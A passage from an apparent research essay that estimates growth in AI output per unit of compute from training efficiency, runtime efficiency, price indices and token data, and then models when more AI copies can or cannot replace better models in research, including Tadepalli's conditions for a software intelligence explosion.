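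*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results that developers had published for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It fits a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, its training data and the year it came out, and treats the effect of the year as the effect of better algorithms. In Tadepalli's summary, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is 2.7-fold progress a year. The 95% range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold progress a year.

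Compute and algorithms are hard to separate statistically with this approach because the developers with the most compute also tended to have the best algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill corrected for this in 2025 and found that algorithmic progress may have been an order of magnitude smaller. Applied to the total gain of about 22,000-fold that they cite from Ho and colleagues, this correction would leave about 2,200-fold, which is still a doubling every year.

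Researchers have since tried to estimate software progress from models' abilities instead of their loss. In December 2025, Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which combines many tests into a single scale of ability. Tadepalli reports that the paper attributes 0.30 units of yearly progress on this scale to software and 0.27 to compute. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software must have multiplied effective compute by about 5.3 a year.

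Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker instead used the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They estimated software progress of 3.6-fold a year from its growth. Their 95% range is about 2-fold to 37-fold, which is compatible with nearly every other estimate in the literature.

### Inferring runtime efficiency from prices

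Companies rarely publish how much runtime compute their models use, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues worked from prices in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. The price data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

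They then removed every model that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted a trend to the rest. At a constant score on the GPQA Diamond science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, or 4.6-fold for open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues then divided by the fall in hardware costs, which left a 3.2-fold fall a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli uses this figure in the form of 1.17 log points a year (e^1.17 is about 3.2).

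The hardware correction looks slightly too large. It divides by 1.43, which assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. But the cited Epoch AI analysis is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and a 30% improvement means dividing by 1.3, which would raise the software figure to about 3.5. If the analysis counts only FLOP per dollar, the software figure also still includes savings from faster memory.

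The choice of models makes a much bigger difference. Without the rule that removed inferior models, the trend for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond falls from 3.2 to 0.85 (90% range 0.4 to 1.7), which means the runtime compute needed for a given score rose slightly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that a buyer will normally choose the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of other models may have been optimising for speed or other skills. The rule is reasonable for estimating what the best available software can do. But it also removes the models that failed to improve on earlier ones, so the remaining trend is a poor guide to the average model in use.

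Progress also depends on the difficulty of the task. Among all models, the price of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* cites an experimental study by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 after accounting for hardware. The paper compares this with its own result of around 3-fold a year, but the 3.1-fold gain took two years. That is only about 1.8-fold a year, much closer to the trend for the lowest scores.

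| Compute needed for | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to match AlexNet | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Training for a given ImageNet accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Pretraining for a given language performance | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training for a given time horizon | 3.6-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Training for a given combined benchmark score | 5.3-fold | not given |
| Running an open-weight model at a given GPQA Diamond score | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |

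Estimates of software progress that compare the best models of successive years may be too high if they ignore how long each model reasons, because the later models also use more runtime compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the improvement over time disappears when they hold cost constant.

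### Why prices fall faster than software improves

The price of a job depends on how many FLOP it takes, what a FLOP costs and how much profit the seller adds. The number of FLOP per job is the inverse of output per FLOP, which in the formula is a_I × (a_T × T)^c. If the margin is the price divided by the cost, the amount of work a customer gets per dollar grows at the rate

g(work per dollar) = g(FLOP per dollar) − g(margin) + g(a_I) + c·g(a_T) + c·g(T)

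Only the terms with a_I and a_T belong in S. The last term is the effect of larger training runs, including the savings from overtraining and distillation. The decomposition already counts this effect through T^c. In price data, these savings look like better software.

Epoch AI has reported the fastest price declines. It tracked the price per token of models that reached certain scores on six benchmarks and found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Some of the steepest declines covered only the most recent year of data, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

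*The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report by Epoch AI's David Roodman and Luke Emberson, corrects for token use. It tracks the cheapest model to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Stewart gives the main result, that prices fell about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* ("Neither electricity nor batteries") reports quarterly falls of 39% to 43% for games and 50% to 52% for mathematics. At those rates, prices fall at least 7-fold a year for games and at least 16-fold for mathematics.

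One of Roodman and Emberson's examples is the cost of getting about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions right. OpenAI's o3 could do this for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, could do it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall.

Luna's price cut shows how loosely prices can follow software efficiency. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced an 80% price cut for Luna and a 20% cut for the larger Terra model. A 20% saving in serving costs would roughly explain Terra's new price, but it would explain only a factor of 1.25 in Luna's fivefold reduction. OpenAI credits efficiency gains at every level of its system, so some of the remaining factor of four may be technical. The company may also have accepted a lower margin to compete. Willison points out that the cut made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

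Roodman and Emberson found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. On average, the price falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches the level, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, these rates would cut the price 75-fold and 4.7-fold. One explanation, which they did not test, is that the first company to offer a new ability can charge a premium until others catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* concludes that the cost of producing such abilities need not fall as fast as their price.

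The slower rate of 4.7-fold is close to the 4.6-fold annual fall that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found for open-weight models, where profit margins should be small. This fits the idea that much of the initial decline comes from competition. However, the benchmarks and periods differ, so the match could be a coincidence.

Average spending is even less informative about software, because customers change what they buy. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million AI tokens fell by 41% after March 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. But the share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, so part of the saving came from businesses choosing weaker models.

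Removing margins and hardware still doesn't isolate S. The 3.2-fold annual gain for open-weight models is an estimate of growth in output per FLOP, and therefore in T^c × S. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explicitly include better data and distillation in algorithmic progress. If the training compute behind these models grew fivefold a year and c is 0.5, T^c grew 2.2-fold and S grew 1.4-fold. If c is 1, larger training runs alone would have brought a fivefold gain, and software would have had to get worse for the total to be 3.2.

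This odd result most likely arises because c is below 1 for short science questions, or because the cheapest open models benefited from only part of the growth in training compute. If those models did not benefit at all, the whole 3.2-fold gain comes from software. For c = 0.5, S therefore ranges from 1.4 to 3.2, not counting the statistical uncertainty, which is much wider. A forecaster who used the 13-fold fall in prices as S would overstate software progress by a factor of 4 to 9 every year.

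### When better algorithms need more compute

In the two-efficiency formula, software researchers can raise a_T regardless of the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption by looking for the individual advances behind the 22,000-fold gain attributed to the years 2012 to 2023.

Researchers began with a modern 3.6-million-parameter model and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most changes made little difference. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, saved less than 5% of training compute. A newer activation function, a simple formula inside the model, gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain.

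The gains also overlapped. When the team reversed four improvements at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.3, rather than the 3.4 expected from the separate results. They compare reversing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying gains from separate papers can therefore greatly overstate what a developer gets from combining them.

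The large gains appeared only when they varied the scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, and the LSTM is an older network that was common before it. As training compute increased, loss fell faster for the transformer than for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew.

Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the transformer's advantage reaches a factor of 352. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing parameters and data contributes another factor of 3.7, because the inefficiency caused by the earlier rule also grew with scale. All other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6. In the current version of the paper, these gains multiply to about 3,360, of which a factor of 1,309 depends on scale. The abstract still gives an earlier version's total of 6,930,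 and Tadepalli uses that version's figure of 2,700 for the part that depends on scale. For a model trained with just 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of 20.

These numbers rely on a long extrapolation from small models, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change them considerably. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried with LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution at only 7-fold, about 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% in the newer study. But they acknowledged that this could be too low if the transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute. Earlier experiments mostly found that new algorithms don't change how fast loss falls with scale, though one on speech recognition found a steeper curve for transformers.

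If the extrapolation is roughly right, training efficiency depends on training compute. We can write this as a_T = b × T^δ, where b contains the gains that are the same at every scale. The training part of the formula becomes

(a_T × T)^c = b^c × T^(c × (1 + δ))

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers would gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this gives a δ of about 0.3. With c = 0.5 for the older design, the exponent on physical training compute is 0.65.

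Measured against ordinary transformers, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage and therefore no growth. Both results are correct, but a forecast has to measure S and c against the same reference. The values of c for language models come from experiments with transformers, so T^c already includes the transformer's steeper improvement with scale. If a forecaster takes c = 0.5 from such experiments and then adds 63% a year in training efficiency from the comparison with LSTMs, estimated output per FLOP grows 2.9-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold and is 3.4 times too high after five years.

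The growth rates in the formula are also no longer independent. If training compute grew only 2.7-fold a year instead of fivefold, the yearly gain over LSTMs would fall from 63% to about 35%. A forecaster who models a chip shortage by lowering g(T) but continues the historical software trend would therefore be too optimistic. Slower compute growth could also delay new discoveries, because an advance that helps mainly in large models may look unimpressive in a small experiment. S also varies across the industry, since a developer with a small budget gains less from the same algorithm than one with a large budget.

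A developer can benefit from scale-dependent progress even if its compute stays constant. With a fixed budget of 10^22 FLOP, a developer that switched from LSTMs to transformers would have immediately gained a factor of several hundred. Tadepalli, who studies software progress with a fixed amount of compute, counts only the 2.6-fold gain that is independent of scale. Over 11 years this comes to 0.09 log points a year, the lowest of the four estimates that he averages. For a developer with a fixed but large budget, the full gain of 3,360-fold is arguably more appropriate, which comes to 0.74 log points a year. Using it would raise his average only from 0.92 to 1.03 log points, or from 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold a year, because this estimate has a weight of one sixth.

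## Multiplying the factors and checking the product against measured output

Splitting software into runtime efficiency (a_I) and training efficiency (a_T) gives the formula Y = (a_I × I) × (a_T × T)^c. Runtime compute grows about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length, and the largest training run grows about fivefold a year. Estimates of software gains vary widely, so the calculation below starts with a round figure of threefold a year for each efficiency.

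### The growth account

| Factor | Growth per year | Effect on output if c = 0.5 | Effect on output if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime compute | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Runtime efficiency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest training run | 5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Training efficiency | 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| AI output (product) | | 40 | 153 |

With c = 0.5, output doubles about every ten weeks and grows almost 1,600-fold in two years. With c = 1, it doubles about every seven weeks. A forecaster who counts software only once, as a threefold gain in runtime efficiency, gets 23-fold growth a year for c = 0.5 and 51-fold for c = 1.

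The next table changes one input at a time, using the ranges from earlier sections. All other inputs keep their starting values, including c = 0.5.

| Input changed | From | To | Growth of AI output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off exponent c | 0.5 | 1 | 40 to 153 |
| Runtime efficiency | 1.5 | 6.8 | 20 to 90 |
| Training efficiency | 1.8 | 6.3 | 31 to 57 |
| Runtime compute | 2.6 | 4.6 | 30 to 53 |
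| Largest training run | 4 | 6 | 35 to 43 |

The exponent and runtime efficiency affect output growth far more than the inputs researchers know best. Newer figures for the other inputs change the result modestly. If training efficiency grows 3.6-fold a year, as the estimate from time horizons suggests, and c = 0.5, the result depends on how runtime compute is measured. Output grows 59-fold if runtime compute is measured as capacity for agents with long contexts, which grew 4.6-fold, and 33-fold if it is measured as eight-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6-fold.

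A single company can depart much further from these averages. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025. That year, the share of its compute spending that went to running models rose from about a quarter to about half. If its FLOP was divided in the same proportions as its spending, OpenAI's runtime compute grew seven- or eightfold in a year. It can't keep up this growth for long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

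The threefold gain in runtime efficiency is the weakest number here, because researchers inferred it from prices. If the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models already includes the effects of larger training runs and better training methods, AI output grows by 3.4 × 3.2, or about 11-fold a year, whatever the value of c. Their 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 gives yearly growth of 5-fold to 23-fold.

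The 40-fold account holds only if output per FLOP grows almost 12-fold a year. It may grow that fast on work harder than the short science questions behind the 3.2-fold figure.

### Forethought's 25-fold growth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives a simpler account of AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Runtime compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running models grows tenfold, so the number of AI researchers that the world's chips could run grows 25-fold a year.

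The paper supports the tenfold figure in two ways, starting with a price comparison. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 customers could buy a better model for about $0.04. That is a 500-fold fall, but it reflects cheaper hardware and thinner margins as well as better software.

The second argument is the training-runtime trade-off. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and training efficiency threefold, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold. Each doubling of effective training compute "very roughly" halves the compute needed to run a model of given ability. This argument sets c to 1 in the formula and assumes no separate gain in runtime efficiency. Under the same assumptions, the growth account gives 51-fold growth, mainly because its runtime compute grows faster and it doesn't round the training gains down to ten. With c = 0.5, it gives only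 13-fold growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises its estimate to 75-fold if improvements made after pretraining add another factor of three. This is the least secure step in the calculation, because the factor comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic and, as the paper notes, many of these improvements work by using more runtime compute. The gain has to be discounted for the extra compute used per job before it can count as a gain in output per FLOP.

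The paper also compares the growth of AI research effort, 2,400% a year, with that of human research effort, about 4% a year, and concludes that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster. That ratio uses yearly percentages. Continuous rates are better suited to growth this fast, and they give a ratio of about 80.

### The Bank of Canada's estimate

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated the output of the whole US AI sector in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper. They started with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They used each chip type's power draw and share of the total stock to convert this electricity use into hours of chip time, then valued those hours at the lowest contract rental rates for each type.

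| Year | Value of AI compute | Computing power in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |

Spending therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year and physical compute about 3.1-fold. As a cross-check, Korinek and McKelvey estimated worldwide spending from chip sales, which grew 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. They had almost no data on how companies divide compute, so they assumed that every year half went to running models and half to training and research.

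Converting spending into output requires a deflator, a price index that removes the effect of price changes. The deflator for running models used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. It tracked the price per input token of the cheapest model in each ability tier. A new tier entered the index one month after it first appeared, so the arrival of a better model did not by itself count as a price change. On this index, prices fell 35-fold a year. But answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, and correcting for the added length reduced the fall to 16-fold a year.

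Dividing spending by this index gives 39-fold growth a year in the output of running models. For training, the estimate uses the finding by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance falls by about two thirds a year, which gives almost ninefold growth. The two halves, running and training, together grew about 24-fold.

The 39-fold figure almost matches the account's 40-fold, but this is weak evidence for the formula. Both calculations rely on the assumptions that output rises in proportion to compute and that benchmark scores fairly measure quality, and Korinek and McKelvey did not count finished work. They also apply the gains of the cheapest model in each tier to all the compute that serves users, much as the formula applies the largest training run to all runtime compute. Finally, they assume stable profit margins, so if margins shrank, they counted the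 fall in profit as output growth.

A dollar bought about 1.3 times as much compute each year in their data. Dividing the 16-fold fall in price by that figure leaves a gain of about 12.5-fold in output per unit of compute, four times what Gundlach and colleagues found. Both groups used the prices of models at fixed levels of ability, so their estimates differ mostly because of how they built the index and which models they followed.

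### How the price index determines the answer

A third approach gives much slower growth. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. He used them to build a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a token changed from January 2025 to July 2026, holding the model's ability constant. It covers the whole range of models on sale, while the Bank of Canada's index follows only the cheapest in each tier.

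Zhu's main estimate is a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. An index that follows each model's own price, as official statistics often do, fell only 7% a year, because companies rarely change the price of an existing model. Almost all the improvement came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall.

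The estimate depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the nine that Zhu could test showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. When he left those six out, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price shrank to about 29% a year, and the range around that estimate included zero.

The table applies several price indices to the spending growth that Korinek and McKelvey found. The periods differ, so the results show only how much the choice of index matters.

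| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey, cheapest model in each tier | 16-fold | 39-fold |
| Roodman and Emberson, cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 32-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 11-fold |
| Zhu, models on sale at constant ability | 1.7-fold | 4-fold |
| Zhu, each model's own price | 1.07-fold | 2.6-fold |

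The same chips and dollars thus give anything from 2.6-fold to 39-fold growth. The last row is too low for AI output as the formula defines it, because it ignores nearly all improvement in new models. The first two rows would be right if buyers always switched at once to the cheapest model that could do the job, but many don't. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that prices at constant ability fell 7-fold when every model counted equally and 21-fold when he weighted them by tokens sold. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that buyers move towards the models with the best value, and that the fourfold figure is too low.

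None of these per-token figures measures the cost of a completed task. Zhu tried to estimate that cost by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests, and could not establish any decline. But his token counts all date from July or August 2026, so he had to apply them to earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Roodman and Emberson's estimate of a 13-fold fall. His result therefore doesn't test their estimate. Still, longer answers can easily cancel a moderate fall in token prices. If the price per token falls 1.7-fold and the answer becomes 2.2 times longer, the answer costs about 30% more.

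A buyer who always moves on to the hardest feasible work may see little of the price decline that shows up for a fixed task. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps, however good the model is. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that on tasks frontier models can complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge. These tasks have become much longer, but that percentage has not risen. So at the frontier, a dollar buys about as many hours' worth of human work as before, or more, and earlier models probably couldn't have finished these tasks.

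### Tokens and revenue

Epoch AI has compared capacity with use. In May 2026 it cited Google's claim that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. It also cited an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together were processing 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both totals had grown about tenfold in a year, three times as fast as hardware capacity for a fixed model.

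The tenfold growth happens to be close to the 11-fold account, but agents can inflate token counts because they send mostly the same text to the model at every step. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, 90% of the tokens in runs of Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort were old text that the system read from its cache. Output tokens were only 3.6% of the total but more than half of the cost. If a service handled no cached tokens last year and handles ten times as many tokens this year, 90% of them cached, it reads and generates the same amount of new text as before.

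Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers might want. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens each per day if there were 25 input tokens for every output token. If all programmers who use AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what NVIDIA's newest racks could supply for requests with 128,000 tokens of context, but it assumes that all these programmers would use as many tokens as the heaviest users at two of the richest companies.

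Anthropic's revenue rose 1,127%, or about 12-fold, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing only fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Adjusted for Zhu's average price decline, Anthropic's revenue implies that the work it sold grew about 20-fold, and a faster decline would imply more growth. But some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from a competitor, so this overstates growth for the industry.

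### Why the measures disagree

The choice of price index explains much of the gap between the figures, but capacity can also differ from useful work for reasons that no price index corrects for.

The formula uses the largest training run as T, but much of the world's runtime compute serves small models. If the mix stays the same and small models improve as fast as large ones, this lowers the level of output but not its growth. A shift in the mix does affect growth. For example, customers who move from a large model to a small one can process far more tokens on the same chips, which would help explain why tokens have grown faster than capacity. Output also grows if the small model does the job as well as the large one, but otherwise the extra tokens overstate the gain. According to Korinek and McKelvey, who mention users running powerful models on simple tasks, the opposite mistake is also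 common.

Another reason is that cheaper work is often less valuable. Suppose the bug-fixing company's output rises from 1,000 fixes a day to 8,000. It presumably started with the bugs that crashed its customers' software, and by the end it may be correcting the spacing of menus. All 8,000 fixes pass review, so AI output has risen eightfold, but the value of the fixes has risen by less. Buyers keep adding jobs until the last one is worth roughly what it costs, so when the price falls 16-fold, they add jobs worth as little as a sixteenth of the least valuable ones before. A 2.4-fold rise in spending on AI can therefore be consistent with a 39-fold rise in output.

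Chips can also sit idle or do work other than serving customers. If Exponential View's 5 billion tokens a second include input, as Google's figure very likely does, only about 40 to 560 million of them are output, depending on the length of requests. By Epoch AI's capacity estimates, NVIDIA's Blackwell racks could produce that output in 3% to 8% of their time if every request went to a model like Kimi K2.6. Even if half of the racks trained models or ran experiments and the rest were busy half of the time, the tokens would take up only about 11% to 31% of the remaining capacity. These racks also make up less than half of the world's AI compute.

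The gap may be partly because the best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, providers give up throughput to answer faster, and chips also generate images and video. The token estimate may also be too low. Idle chips are probably not the main explanation, since Anthropic has had to ration its customers' use. A gap this large shows that it is risky to infer how much work chips do from how many are installed.

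### From activity to finished products

A completed task is often only one step towards something people use. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study of software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

So programmers wrote up to 2.8 times as much code and released 1.3 times as much software. If releases kept growing 1.3-fold for every 2.8-fold increase in code, a 40-fold increase in code would bring only about 2.6 times as many releases. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 2.8-fold increase is the highest one found and better models may take over more of the work between writing code and releasing it. People currently do much of that work, which limits the effect of additional code. Some of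 the code may also have gone into improving each release rather than making more of them, but downloads stayed flat, so there is little sign of this.

The finding doesn't contradict the formula, but it shows how much Y depends on the stated quality of the work. Y may have risen nearly threefold if it counts code changes that pass automatic tests, but it may hardly have risen if it counts programs that people choose to install.

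Use of AI inside research shows the same problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but nobody expects research output to grow that much. Another analysis on the page, which comes closer to measuring finished work, found that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. The figures don't show how many of those papers mathematicians would have written without AI.

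Korinek and McKelvey calculated an upper bound on AI's effect on US growth. If all the quality gains they measured had passed straight into final goods and services, growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They don't claim that this happened, and they regard the link between benchmark scores and economic value as uncertain.

### What would confirm or refute the predicted growth

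In the most direct test, researchers would give the best available system a fixed set of real jobs, have people judge the results by a fixed standard, and record the FLOP used per accepted result. They would repeat the test every year with new jobs of the same kind, so that models couldn't have trained on the answers. The bug-fixing company now needs about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per good fix.

| Account | FLOP per good fix after one year | After two years |
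|---|---|---|
| 40-fold growth of output | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| 11-fold growth of output | 5.0 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^15 |

After two years the predictions differ by a factor of 13, so even a rough measurement could tell them apart. If the compute per fix had hardly fallen, both accounts would be wrong for this kind of work, however many chips the world had added. The test would need to cover several kinds of jobs, since c probably differs between them.

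A mismatch between the product and measured output would not show which factor was responsible. To isolate c, a developer would have to train models of different sizes with the same methods and data, then compare how much runtime compute they need for the same jobs. To check I, companies would have to publish how much of their compute they use to serve users and how heavily they use those chips.

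Prices are an easier but less reliable test. Researchers could record each model's prices and its token use per task in the same month, which would remove the main weakness in Zhu's estimate. If the price of a completed task stayed flat for several years while hardware got cheaper and margins held steady, rapid growth in output per FLOP would be hard to believe. A few months of flat prices, as in early 2026, are much weaker evidence, because a chip shortage can keep prices up while efficiency improves.

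Slow growth in software releases, downloads or GDP would not refute the formula by itself, because they all depend on what people do with the work. A company with a long queue of separate jobs and an automatic way to check them could provide stronger evidence against it. If the company used 3.4 times as much compute to run the newest models but completed only 3.4 times as many jobs of the same quality, a year of larger training runs and better software would have added nothing to its output per FLOP.

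## When more copies cannot replace a better model

Under the formula Y = I × T^c × S, extra runtime compute can always make up for a smaller training run. This is plausible for routine bugs, which the company from the earlier examples can spread over as many copies of the model as it likes. It is much less plausible for redesigning the company's database, which a weak model may get wrong every time.

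Tadepalli illustrates the objection with Alec Radford, the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Standard growth models add all research effort into a single quantity, so in these models enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

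### Efficiency and capability

In Tadepalli's terms, efficiency is output per unit of runtime compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. A larger training run improves both, but T^c includes only the efficiency gain.

Suppose a new model has ten times the training compute of the company's current one. With c = 0.5, T^c correctly gives a 3.2-fold gain in output per FLOP on routine bugs. The new model can also redesign the database, which the old one could not do with any amount of runtime compute, so no value of c describes this second gain.

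We can add the missing condition by writing the formula for one task at a time:

Y_j = I_j × T^c × S if T ≥ T_j, and Y_j = 0 if T < T_j

Y_j is the output on task j, I_j is the runtime compute spent on it, and T_j is the smallest training run that can produce a model able to do task j. Better algorithms lower T_j. Davidson's forecasts already use such thresholds. A sharp threshold is a simplification, since many models succeed at a task occasionally before they do so reliably.

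### When tasks depend on each other

A huge amount of AI work on some tasks may add little if the remaining tasks limit the result. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, people can do every task and AI can do a share α of them. L is the number of researchers. X is the work AI supplies, measured in researcher-equivalents, and equals runtime compute times efficiency.

The tasks are complements, which means that extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well it does so. Tadepalli assumes a value between 0 and 1, and near 0 extra work on one task hardly helps with another. If people and AI divide the tasks in the best way, their research capacity is

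R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

For σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

This holds until α reaches X/(X + L). Beyond that point, AI's work is divided among so many tasks that some researchers contribute more by returning to tasks AI could do, and capacity is L + X.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and its AI systems supply the work of 900 more. The table shows its research capacity in researcher-equivalents for σ = 0.5. The middle column multiplies the AI's work by 40, which is one year's growth in the previous section's starting account.

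| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 900 | X = 36,000 | X unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 399 | 400 |
| 75% | 800 | 1,561 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 8,163 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 35,430 | 1 million |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, 40 times as much AI work raises research capacity by 11%, because the 100 researchers still have to do the other half. If the amount of AI work stays at 900, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% does not increase capacity, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. If both the share and the amount of AI work rise, from the top left of the table to 99% and 36,000, capacity rises almost 100-fold.

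In the full model, research improves AI technology, which raises both efficiency and capability, while new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, research capacity grows only as fast as the slower-growing of X and the ceiling in the last column. Tadepalli calls progress that keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers a "software intelligence explosion". Such an explosion requires both growth rates to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The factor that grows more slowly in the long run is not necessarily the one that limits research today. A laboratory in the first row would gain little from efficiency this year, even if capability were improving faster than efficiency.

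### Tadepalli's calibration

To test the two conditions, Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and how many times the ceiling on research capacity does. He calls these numbers returns, and both must exceed one for an explosion to occur.

For efficiency, he divides his average estimate of software progress, 0.92 log points a year, by growth in research staff at leading AI companies, which he estimates at 0.86 log points (2.4-fold) a year. The result, 1.07, means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than an explosion requires.

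Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task that takes people less time than its horizon and none that take longer. He also assumes that the share of working hours in tasks above a given length falls as a power of that length, with an exponent of 1.31. Under these assumptions, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before.

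The horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this to software. With σ = 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's economic model GATE, this gives

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

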